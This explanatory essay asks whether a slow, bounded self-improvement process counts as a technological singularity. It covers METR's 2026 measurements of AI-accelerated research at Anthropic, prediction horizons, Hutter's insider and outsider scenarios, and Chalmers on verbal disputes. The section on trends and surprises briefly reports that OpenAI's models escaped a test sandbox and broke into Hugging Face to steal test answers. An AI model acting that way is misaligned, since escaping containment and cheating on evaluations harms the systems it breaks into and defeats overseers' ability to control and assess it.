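A list of n items can start in n! different orders (n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the algorithm has to find out which one it has been given. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any method that always works must therefore use at least

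log₂(n!)

comparisons in the worst case. With three items there are six orders. Two comparisons can distinguish only four, so three comparisons are necessary. With a million items, the minimum is about 18.5 million.

Sorting by comparison has had little room to improve since 1945, when John von Neumann invented merge sort. A simple method that compares every item with every other needs 500 billion comparisons to sort a million items. Merge sort, which sorts the two halves of the list separately and then combines them, needs at most 19 million, fewer by a factor of about 26,000. No other method based on comparisons can lower that maximum by more than another 2 or 3 per cent.

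Even this ceiling applies only to methods that sort by comparing items. If the items are whole numbers, a program can sort them without comparing any two, by putting them into piles by their last digit, then by the digit before it, and so on. Similarly, Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information.

Most problems have no such proof. Multiplying two square tables of numbers, a basic step in running an AI model, takes about n³ multiplications with the method taught in schools, where n is the number of rows. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about n^2.81, and others have since reduced the exponent to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because a program has to produce all n² numbers in the answer. Nobody knows how close to 2 it can get, even though the problem is simple to state and people have studied it for more than half a century.

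A ceiling on general intelligence would be much harder to prove, because mathematicians would first have to define exactly what the task is and what counts as a solution. Intelligence covers an open-ended set of tasks, and much of it consists of using regularities in the world. A method that does no better than guessing on random data may do extremely well on real data, so we could learn little about the limits in our world from a proof that covers all possible worlds.

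The ceiling is at least as high as the human brain's performance. Brains learn to speak from far less text than a language model needs, so software that learns much more efficiently must be possible. But the best design may be far better than a brain, and a brain's hardware is different from a computer chip.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guessed at these unknowns and ran a model many times with different combinations of values. They assumed that handing the research over to AI would itself make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, and that software could then improve by another 6 to 16 powers of ten. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

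These figures describe a large surge that usually ends well before a machine reaches anything like infinite ability. The two researchers used their judgment to choose the ranges behind the percentages, so the percentages are best read as what informed people might expect. A reader who thinks r is probably 0.7 would get a much smaller surge from the same model.

A ceiling also affects growth long before a machine reaches it. Improvements must get harder to find as fewer remain, so r has to fall. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero over 40 doublings of efficiency, which is about the 12 powers of ten that Forethought allowed for software. If β stays at 1, r drops below 1 after about seven doublings, when the machine is 100 times as efficient as it was at the start. The growth rate peaks at that point, at only 1.6 times its starting value.

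By the twentieth doubling, the growth rate has fallen to a quarter of its starting value. Those twenty doublings, a millionfold gain, take about 12 years, compared with 3.6 if r had stayed at 1.2. The machine still has most of the distance to the ceiling to cover, and its percentage growth keeps falling as it does so. A process can therefore begin as an explosion under the growth view but be the slow case for nearly all of its duration.

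### Measurements of AI-driven research in 2026

Until recently, arguments about r had to rely on research done by humans. In 2026, outsiders got their first look at a company whose AI systems were doing a substantial part of the research. Anthropic's safety policy had set a threshold at the point where AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* By the time it reached that threshold, Anthropic planned to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happened inside its AI development.

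Anthropic concluded more than once that it hadn't reached the threshold. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report in May and didn't think the evidence supported that conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a small survey asking staff how much the models helped them, which people judge poorly. In August, Anthropic publicly reported a considerable speed-up from AI, though less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

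METR then spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. It mainly concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to the same post, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

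METR's estimate relies heavily on an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier figure was 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

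When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely fitted to the tests than other companies' models. Infobae also reports METR's warnings that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, both of which could exaggerate the speed-up.

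METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If growth in computing power had supplied half of the earlier progress and kept supplying the same amount, the contribution from everything else must have tripled for the total to double. However, Rodriguez notes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, even if they can't explain why it continued.

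Readers can't check most of this. METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

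### What a doubled pace says about r

Whenever AI systems join the human researchers, research effort, L, rises and progress gets faster, whatever the value of r. A doubling of the pace therefore doesn't show that r is above 1. With β = 1, doubling the pace takes 1.8 times as much research effort if r = 1.2 and 2.7 times as much if r = 0.7. Either increase is plausible for a company that has given its staff capable AI assistants. The two cases can be told apart only later, when AI does all the work and the growth of L depends on the growth of A.

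The shape of the data is ambiguous in the same way. METR compared one period with another, so it found a line with a single bend in October 2025. A line that bends once and then stays straight describes a step up in the growth rate, like the one in the Industrial Revolution, while accelerating growth would keep bending the line. One year of data after the bend is too little to tell which is happening, particularly when growth could have sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

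Anthropic was also buying more computing power during this time. Some of the extra AI assistants ran on new chips, so their work was partly the result of buying hardware rather than improving software. The ratio r describes what would happen if hardware stayed fixed, and no AI company has ever tried to do its research that way.

A better clue may be the difference between what staff reported and what the company achieved. Employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic's typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the company said this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

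But suppose the figure of 12 was right for half of the work that goes into a new model, and AI didn't help with the other half at all. The whole job would then go 1.85 times as fast, which is close to what METR measured. Even infinitely fast assistants could at most double the company's speed. The unassisted half is an example of the weak links that Jones expects to slow economic growth, and further acceleration would have to come from speeding up that half.

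AI had not taken over that part of the work by October. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR cautioned that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. The doubling is therefore consistent with the view of Cunningham and colleagues, also from 2026, that AI's feedback into AI research was not yet strong enough for an explosion.

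METR looked for signs that progress would soon slow down. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and no strong diminishing returns. This is the report's most direct evidence about r, and it favours acceleration. But METR said it wasn't confident in the result, and it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more. An observer could also easily miss a slowdown over a period as short as a year, because in the example with r = 0.7, the second doubling takes only about six weeks longer than the first.

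METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The announcement is thus mostly a forecast that the pace will hold or increase, made by people who have seen evidence that the public hasn't.

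On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI couldn't yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he also announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify either promise. How much a 14-day wait matters depends on r. If r = 0.7, the twentieth doubling takes 26 years and the wait would be trivial, but if r = 1.2, that doubling takes 13 days and the wait would roughly double it.

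## Whether slow change can be foreseen

If a machine takes 26 years to double its ability, people have much longer to study it before it is twice as capable than if it takes 13 days. This is the simplest reason to think that slow change is easier to foresee, and that the slow case therefore might not be a singularity on the prediction view. But it applies to people who live through the change, whereas a forecaster today has to predict the machine's later versions without having studied any of them.

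### A horizon that moves

A *prediction horizon* is how far ahead an observer can forecast with useful accuracy. Weather forecasters have a horizon of roughly ten days. It moves forward with them, so each morning they can forecast a day that was too far ahead the morning before.

Something similar could happen with self-improving machines. Suppose people can usefully forecast what a machine will do as long as it is no more than twice as capable as the best machine they have already studied. The forecasting horizon is then the time the machine takes to double its capability, though the factor of two is arbitrary. On the three example paths, the horizon shrinks from about six years to three days with p = 1.5, stays at about seven years with p = 1, and grows from about eight years to 5,900 years with p = 0.5.

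People also need time to study each new version of the machine. If they need five years, we have to subtract five years from every horizon. With p = 1, they can then see about two years ahead. With p = 1.5, the second doubling takes only 4.1 years, so the machine doubles again before they finish studying it.

Slowing growth doesn't guarantee foresight either, because foresight depends on how fast the machine changes compared with how fast people learn. In the variant with p = 0.5 and a speed constant a thousand times larger, only the last doubling takes more than five years. People would be unable to see ahead for almost the whole process, even though its percentage growth fell throughout.

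Slow change also lets forecasters learn from their mistakes. On the 20-year path, they could check three rounds of five-year forecasts by year 15. Over those rounds, the machine's capability would have risen by factors of about 1.8, 2.3 and 4, to level 16. In the next five years it would rise by a factor of 62,500. On the 20,000-year path, forecasters could check thousands of rounds, and capability would never rise by a larger percentage in one round than in the round before.

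This assumes that people keep what they learn. Twenty thousand years is about 800 generations, and the oldest writing is only about 5,000 years old. A civilization that lost its records of earlier machines would have to start studying them again.

### Why more time may not help

A later horizon doesn't help someone forecasting today. Every path from level 1 to level one million takes about twenty doublings. If the forecaster has a 90 per cent chance of getting each doubling right, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all twenty right is about 12 per cent, whether the doublings take 20 years or 20,000.

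The longer process may even be harder to picture. After ten years of very fast change, many of the same people would still be alive and speaking the same languages. After 10,000 years, everything else about human life could also have changed, for reasons unrelated to machines.

A different objection is that even the people who live through the change won't understand it. If the obstacle is the gap between minds, as Vinge argued, there may be a level of intelligence that people can't follow however long they study it. House mice, for example, have lived alongside people for more than ten thousand years and don't seem to understand us any better. Suppose that level is 100 times human ability. The machine reaches it after 18 years with p = 1.5 and after 180 years with p = 0.5, so slower growth delays the failure to understand but doesn't prevent it.

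People, unlike mice, could ask a machine at level 100 for help, and it might explain what a machine at level 200 was likely to do. People already rely on organizations for this kind of help. In the email discussion among Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan said he thought companies already had superhuman abilities, and that in this sense the singularity had happened. He mentioned a claim that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. Even if that is true, passengers can predict that the plane will probably land safely.

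The people who build a 747 want it to land safely, and inspectors can check their work. But people who relied on one machine to explain another would have to trust its honesty and hope that an explanation simple enough for them didn't leave out something important. A slow process would give them longer to check the explanations against events, which is probably the best reason to expect slowness to help.

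### What people outside would see

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Hutter (2012) asked who could observe an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of software minds, perhaps starting with copies of human brains, living in a simulated world on increasingly powerful computers. He called these minds insiders and the ordinary humans watching them outsiders. He assumed very fast growth, but some of his conclusions also apply to slow growth.

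In what Hutter called an inward explosion, the insiders rebuild a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. At first the outsiders can record what happens and replay it in slow motion, but they fall further and further behind. If the insiders live a thousand times faster than people, one day of their activity takes almost three years to watch at human speed. Eventually the recording equipment is too slow as well, and the outsiders can measure only general physical properties, such as heat. Hutter thought the process might then look like a black hole seen from a safe distance, and the outsiders would no longer connect it with intelligence.

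The insiders could slow down to talk to people, but a human brain can take in only a limited amount of information. Adding computer parts to the brain wouldn't solve the problem for long, because the artificial part would come to do most of the thinking and the person would gradually become an insider.

In an outward explosion, the insiders keep the same kind of computer but use more and more matter to build it, so the outsiders have to compete with them for resources. Hutter expected the outsiders to lose and try to flee, until the expansion became too fast to escape. They would certainly notice the explosion as a threat to their survival, but they still wouldn't see intelligence going to infinity.

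If the insiders lived at human speed, the outsiders wouldn't need slow-motion recordings. But Hutter gave another reason outsiders might not understand, which doesn't depend on speed. An efficient society compresses its information by removing every repetition and regularity. Perfectly compressed data looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decode it, however slowly they read it. Hutter suggested only that this might happen, and it would affect the insiders' messages more than their actions, since outsiders who couldn't read any of the messages could still see a new power station.

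How much people could understand also depends on how close they are to the highest possible intelligence. Hutter and a colleague had defined a measure of intelligence that scores every agent between zero and one for how well it achieves goals across many environments. In theory there is a best possible agent, although no computer could run it exactly. If people were already close to that maximum, more advanced machines would differ from them mainly in speed and information, and people could follow the machines by playing recordings of them slowly. Slow change would then restore most of people's foresight. Hutter doubted that people were so close, but he couldn't rule it out.

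### What the insiders would notice

If the insiders' thoughts and their simulated surroundings all speed up equally, the insiders can't tell. An hour-long conversation still feels an hour long. They would notice only if they could see the outside world, where people would seem to move more and more slowly but wouldn't seem any less intelligent.

In Chalmers's example of a speed explosion, speed doubles every two years of the machines' own time, so twenty doublings take 40 machine years but less than four calendar years. The growth exponent p is 1 in machine time, which is ordinary exponential growth, and 2 in calendar time. Under the growth view, the process would therefore count as a singularity only when measured in calendar time.

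Hutter pointed out that a speed explosion is the reverse of falling into a black hole. An astronaut who falls in reaches the centre after a finite time on their own watch, but a distant observer never sees them cross the edge. In a speed explosion, insiders have unlimited time on their own clocks, while outsiders see the explosion end by a definite date.

The insiders could instead use new computers to run more minds. No individual would become faster or more intelligent, but the society might make discoveries sooner. Hutter thought the society might also become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. He doubted that its intelligence could grow without limit, because involving more people in a decision doesn't clearly improve it.

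### Speed and intelligence

A speed explosion may not lead to an intelligence explosion. Toby Walsh made this point with the example of a fast-thinking dog, much like Vinge's. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), such a dog will never beat a decent human at chess.

Hutter considered what happens if only the mind speeds up. It has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gets less new information per hour of its own time. If an experiment takes a calendar year, a mind running a thousand times faster than a person waits a thousand years of its own time for the result. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information but has less time to think about it. Both kinds of speed-up can improve decisions, and both probably have limits.

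Since neither group might notice an intelligence explosion, Hutter asked in what sense one would have happened. He compared this to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The insiders, at least, seem to have a practical way to find out. They could keep a set of problems that nobody in their society could solve, and try them again later with the same amount of thinking time. They should start solving some of them if they had become more intelligent, but not if they had only become faster. This test would work at any pace of change.

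Robin Hanson replied in *Hutter on Singularity* that there have been outsiders before. Foragers lived outside farming societies, and farmers outside industrial cities, where change was faster. These examples show that people can share a planet with a faster society, but not that they could understand one made up of more intelligent minds, since a forager's child who grew up on a farm could become a farmer.

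### Whose clock

Whether the change is slow therefore depends on who experiences it and how they measure time. The 20,000-year path lasts about 250 human lifetimes of 80 years each. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would experience it as 20 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. A machine that ran cold in deep space, at a thousandth of human speed, would experience it as 20 years.

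On the prediction view, the speed of change should be measured relative to whoever has to forecast it, and even among people that speed may differ. Finney expected that new ideas might leave the laboratories much faster than society could adopt them, with some people pushing ahead while others held back, which he called "social shear". Hanson answered that there have always been more ideas than people could put into practice. They could both be right, because unused ideas may have been accumulating for a long time without everyone falling behind equally. In the same year, an engineer who works with the newest machines might be able to see five years ahead, while someone who has never used them might not see even one.

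### Crossing a horizon without noticing

People might also fail to notice when they pass a horizon. After Altman said in July 2026 that we were in the singularity, Nick Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole. In remarks quoted by The Week, he said that the falling person crosses the event horizon and can never return, but to them "everything still seems the same as before".

The physics supports the comparison. A black hole's horizon is the boundary beyond which light can never escape. It isn't a material surface, and a person crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole might feel nothing unusual. Because the horizon is defined by whether light ever escapes, its position depends on what happens later as well as on what is there now. Similarly, whether an AI process has passed a point of no return may depend on developments that haven't happened yet.

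Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and didn't claim that we had crossed such a point. He thought current systems still couldn't keep learning from experience, and compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it was "always their first day at the job".

His comparison fits the slow case well, because gradual change gives people even less to notice. But people may still be able to predict a change they can't reverse. Hutter thought a singularity might already be unavoidable, and compared society to a spaceship whose engines are too weak to escape a nearby black hole. The crew of that ship could still predict that it would fall in.

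Fortune (2025) reports that Altman wrote in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and found it "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He also predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. If he had been past a horizon of prediction, he shouldn't have been able to make a useful forecast a year ahead. Yet in July 2026, according to Shivam, an Anthropic model helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem that had been open for decades. So if there was a horizon, it did not prevent a fairly general one-year forecast.

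### Steady trends and surprising results

Recent forecasts provide limited evidence about what people can foresee while AI is improving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so someone who extended that trend would have expected a best score of about 166 in September 2026. The best score that month was 167, from GPT-6 Astra.

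The same straight-line forecast would have failed if made before April 2024, because the index was then rising only about half as fast as it did later. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and a forecaster who extended the old trend from there would have expected about 154 by September 2026.

People have been worse at predicting particular achievements. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely AI was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave it a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. In 2026, the institute said that the median expert it surveyed still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

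A smooth trend can hide surprising events because a single score doesn't show what the systems will do. Shivam reports that the tasks AI systems could complete about half the time in METR's tests grew from about four minutes of human work for a model released in March 2024 to about twelve hours by early 2026. That is seven or eight doublings in two years. Someone who had predicted this growth perfectly would still not have known what a system capable of twelve-hour tasks would do. In July 2026, by OpenAI's account, its models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking. People had warned that AI systems might cheat, but nobody could have predicted this event from the trend in task length.

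The forecasts in these records covered only a few years, and most were about tests that people had written and could mark, so they don't show whether people can foresee the behaviour of a superintelligence. A forecaster who chooses a trend because it has been smooth so far will also look better at predicting than they are, because the trend may be about to peak. Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators Hanson brought together in 1998, observed that people had been excited in turn by the growth of population, energy use, space travel and computing. He thought they tended to watch whatever was about to peak.

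### How to measure a breakdown

Chislenko also pointed out that every prediction has an observer, who estimates certain quantities for a certain time ahead. If we add a standard of accuracy, we can test whether prediction has broken down. For example:

- **Observer:** a panel of people who get no help from machines.
- **Question:** 200 yes-or-no questions, written in advance, about laws, energy use, scientific discoveries and what the most capable machines will do.
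- **Time span:** five years.
- **Accuracy:** better than a simple forecast based on how often similar things happened in the past.

The Brier score is a common measure of forecasting accuracy. If a forecaster gives an event a probability f, the score is (f − 1)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't, and a panel's result is the average over all the questions. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The superforecasters gave the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3 per cent, and it happened, so they scored about 0.95 on that question. That is close to the worst possible score of 1, but a single miss doesn't show that their forecasts are generally unreliable.

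If B is the panel's score and B₀ is the score of the simple forecast, the panel's skill is

S = 1 − B/B₀

A panel that scores 0.12 when the simple forecast scores 0.20 has a skill of 0.4. If its skill fell to about zero after superhuman machines took over, and stayed there for several rounds, prediction would have broken down for that panel, those questions and that time span. To check whether the machines were responsible, the panel could also answer questions about things the machines didn't influence, such as earthquakes. If its skill fell equally on those, the panel had probably become worse at forecasting.

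The result could depend on the questions. A panel might stay good at predicting the machines' total computing power but lose all skill at predicting what the machines would use it for. In the slow case, the result could also depend on how far ahead the panel must predict. A new panel in each century might pass the five-year test until the machines reached the physical limit, while a panel today had no skill on questions about the year 12,000. But today's panel would probably do badly on those questions even if nobody ever built a superhuman machine, so its failure alone wouldn't make the slow case a singularity.

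## Whether the disagreement is only about a word

Even if a panel measured exactly how far ahead people could forecast in the slow case, some people would still dispute whether it was a singularity, because their definitions don't involve forecasting. Applying the definitions to several cases at once makes it easier to see where they differ.

### Five cases

| Case | Literal infinity | Sustained acceleration | Breakdown of prediction | Great size | Recursive self-improvement |
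|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating growth to a distant limit (p = 1.5, 20 years) | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Steady exponential growth to a distant limit (p = 1, 138 years) | No | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| The slow case (p = 0.5, 20,000 years) | No | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerating growth that stops 21% above human level | No | Depends on where it starts | Probably not | No | Yes |
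| A fast rise, then expansion limited by the speed of light | No | Only at first | Probably | Yes | Perhaps only at first |

Steady exponential growth is strictly a version of the slow case, since its percentage growth rate never rises. The table gives it a separate row, so the row for the slow case covers only growth whose percentage rate keeps falling.

None of the five cases reaches a literal infinity. Four stop at a finite limit. In the fifth, the machine could expand forever if space were endless and static, but it would have reached only a finite volume after any number of years.

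The answers on acceleration depend on measuring growth in percentages. In the slow case, the machine's yearly gain rises a thousandfold, from 0.1 at the start to 100 near the limit, so it accelerates in the everyday sense. But if that were enough, every process with p above 0 would qualify, and the growth view would exclude very little.

The machine that stops 21 per cent above human level is harder to classify. If it starts at human level with p = 1.5, it stops after less than two years, and its growth rate rises only from 10 to 11 per cent. If it starts at a thousandth of human level, its growth rate rises from 0.3 to 11 per cent over about 600 years and ten doublings. Unlike the slow case, which reaches a great size without accelerating, this longer process accelerates but ends with a machine not much better than a good researcher. Someone who requires only sustained acceleration would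 still have to call it a singularity.

Prediction probably fails on the 20-year path because the machine becomes 2,500 times as capable in the last year. With steady or slowing growth, people have more time to study each version, but the machine may still become too intelligent for them to follow. A machine 21 per cent above human level should be easier to follow, since people already work with colleagues who are that much better than they are. In the last case, people could easily forecast the size of the expanding sphere, but not what the machines inside it would do.

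The answers on self-improvement are assumptions, because a growth curve doesn't show what caused the growth. The last case is the least certain, because the expanding machine might only be adding more of the same computers.

Two of the table's columns don't separate the five cases, because literal infinity excludes them all and recursive self-improvement includes them all, at least at first. The table also has the same answers for steady growth and the slow case, although one takes about 145 times as long as the other. Someone deciding how to prepare would care more about that difference than about whether to call either process a singularity.

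### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers borrows an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being to the north of it, then to the east, south and west. He doesn't if it means being in front of it, then to one side, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. People who agree on where the man and the squirrel were at every moment can disagree only about what "going round" means.

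Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the two sides disagree about what a word means. He tests for this by banning the word and asking them to state their disagreement without it. If they can, and if settling the restated disagreement would settle at least part of the original, they were arguing about more than a word. If they can't, the dispute was probably verbal. He allows an exception for a few very basic words, perhaps including "good", because a language may have no other way to express what they mean. "Singularity" isn't one of these, since people can easily discuss growth, forecasts and intelligence without it.

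When each side has its own definition, Chalmers replaces the word with numbered versions. Here, singularity₁ means a long period of rising percentage growth, and singularity₂ means the arrival of machines far beyond human ability. Supporters of the growth view and the size view can then agree that the slow case is a singularity₂ but not a singularity₁. The description of the case already specifies how fast the machine grows and how capable it becomes, so they have nothing left to disagree about, and their dispute about this case was verbal.

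The test gives a different result for other pairs of people. Two supporters of the prediction view may agree on the definition but disagree about whether people could forecast what the machine would do. The description of the slow case doesn't specify this, so their dispute is about facts. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or factual depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on.

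Most people are also arguing about the real world, where nobody has specified the growth rate or the limit. If we remove the word from the question "Will there be a singularity?", several factual questions remain. How fast will machines improve once they do the research, and will each doubling take more or less time than the last? How far above human ability can they get before better software and more hardware stop helping? How well will people be able to forecast what the machines do? The answers are independent enough that someone could be right about the pace and wrong about the limit.

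People may also still disagree about what matters. One person may worry most about a century of inventions arriving in a year, and another about people no longer being the most capable minds on Earth, however gradually that happens. Chalmers recommends asking what role we want a concept to play, then looking for what can play it. If we want "singularity" to warn of sudden shocks, we should define it by the amount of change per year, and the slow case may never produce a shock. The slow case clearly fits if we want the term to mark the end of human superiority, because we should then define it by comparing abilities.

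Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, writes that if a dispute is merely verbal, the right thing to do is to declare it over. But according to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, anyone who accuses philosophers of having a merely verbal dispute has a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers usually choose their words carefully. That burden is easy to meet for the dispute between the growth and size views of the slow case, because the two sides agree on every relevant fact. It would be much harder to meet for the whole debate about the singularity, since people also disagree about the facts.

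### When a definition has consequences

Chalmers himself says that words sometimes matter. A court may have to decide what counts as murder, and people's attitude to an act may change if they start to regard it as torture. Words can also matter for a bet or a prize. The judges of a prize for predicting the date of the singularity would need a definition to choose a winner.

Whether Vernor Vinge's best-known forecast comes true could depend on how "singularity" is defined. In notes for a 2010 talk, *The Technological Singularity*, he repeated his 1993 statement that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. Suppose that by 2030 machines are better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work but are improving by a steady 10 per cent a year. Vinge would be right if the singularity is the arrival of superhuman minds, but wrong if it is runaway improvement.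 He had called each of these the essence of the singularity, so his writing doesn't establish which definition to use.

People may also prepare for the wrong thing. EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* treats "singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI "rapidly attains superhuman intellectual ability". Officials who expected that might want the power to shut down a data centre within hours. For the slow case, they would do better to set up institutions that can keep records and supervise machines for centuries. If they heard only that there would be no singularity, they might do neither, even though machines could be 100 times as capable as people within 180 years.

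Sceptics can cause the same misunderstanding. CITP's series against the singularity defines it as a moment when technological change is so rapid that people have no hope of understanding its implications. An argument that change will never be that rapid may be a good reason to reject this kind of singularity, but it leaves open whether machines will slowly surpass people.

### Nine meanings, nine kinds of evidence

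In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. They are listed here with the kind of evidence each would need.

| Meaning | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change: exponential or faster growth | Long records of output or computing power |
| Self-improving technology: better tools speed up the development of still better ones | How much faster inventors work with newer tools |
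| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems make themselves smarter still | How much each improvement helps with the next |
| Superintelligence | Comparisons between machines and the best humans |
| Prediction horizon | The accuracy of forecasts |
| Phase transition: a new form of organization emerges | Who or what makes the important decisions |
| Complexity disaster: a more connected world becomes richer but less stable, until a crisis forces a change | The size and frequency of crises |
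| Inflexion point: growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down | The date when the yearly gain peaks |
| Infinite progress | None, because nobody can observe an infinity |

Sandberg added that a singularity could be local or global, and could happen on any of four time scales, from computer to historical. Combined with the nine meanings, these give 72 possibilities, though some make little sense. The historical time scale could include the slow case. His first meaning also includes ordinary exponential growth, so steady growth counts as "accelerating change" on his list but not in the table of five cases.

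He even described a "linear singularity", in which machines improve by the same amount every year while human ability stays constant. This is the slow case, with a growth exponent of 0. Suppose a machine starts at zero and gains one point a year, and people's abilities range from 95 to 105. The machine spends 95 years below everyone and then passes the whole human range in ten. People who hadn't been paying attention would think it had suddenly sped up, even though its percentage growth had been falling throughout. If machines overtake people quickly, that is evidence that they have reached human level, but only weak evidence that their improvement is accelerating.

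Someone who collected predicted dates for "the singularity" from Sandberg's survey would find a strange mixture:

- **1925:** the midpoint of an S-curve that D. J. LePoire fitted to the history of physics. If the singularity is an inflexion point, physics has already had one.
- **2053:** the date on which a series of "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thought, converges. Gerald Hawkins based his formula on five data points.
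- **About 2080:** the end of an accelerating pattern that Laurent Nottale and colleagues found in the economic crises of Western civilization.

Averaging these dates would be meaningless, because they don't refer to the same event. None of the three calculations measures how good machines are at designing machines, so we would learn little about an intelligence explosion from even a perfect fit.

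Sandberg made this point about historical trends in general. He thought they probably couldn't support or refute claims about an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because they presuppose a large process that is already under way. A prediction horizon doesn't require growth. In a model by Kay Hamacher, supply and demand repeatedly adjust to each other, and under some market conditions the result is chaotic. Small uncertainties about the market then grow exponentially until forecasts become useless, even though nothing in the model is more intelligent than a person.

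Evidence may also fail to separate two meanings until very late. Sandberg compared two growth equations for a quantity X:

dX/dt = X·(1 + ln X)

dX/dt = X·(1 + (ln X)²)

If X starts at 1, the first gives X = e^(e^t − 1), which accelerates forever but is always finite. The second gives X = e^(tan t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. At t = 1 the two values are 5.6 and 4.7, so the process that becomes infinite is slightly behind. At t = 1.5 they are 33 and 1.3 million. Someone who measured both processes only until t = 1 would have little reason to expect such different outcomes.

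Whether past growth counts for or against a singularity also depends on the definition. Robin Hanson fitted two million years of estimated world output with three exponential growth modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. At least two singularities have already happened if the word means a transition to a new kind of economy, but none has if it means the arrival of superhuman machines. Under the second definition, the data show only that growth has sometimes changed pace abruptly.

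### Dropping the word

Tim Tyler wants people to stop using the word "singularity", complaining in *Against The Singularity* that it is "overloaded with multiple contradictory meanings". *The Singularity is Nonsense* accepts that technology is growing exponentially but objects that nothing about this looks singular. A participant in the debate published as Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity* would keep the word only for things that go to infinity, because it "means a divide by zero". None of the five cases goes to infinity, so in practice this would also mean dropping the word.

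The best reason to drop the word "singularity" is that it leads people to reject claims nobody is making. Sandberg observed that some people assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, so they ignore the whole subject as unphysical. Their objection doesn't apply to the claim that machines will become 100 times as capable as people.

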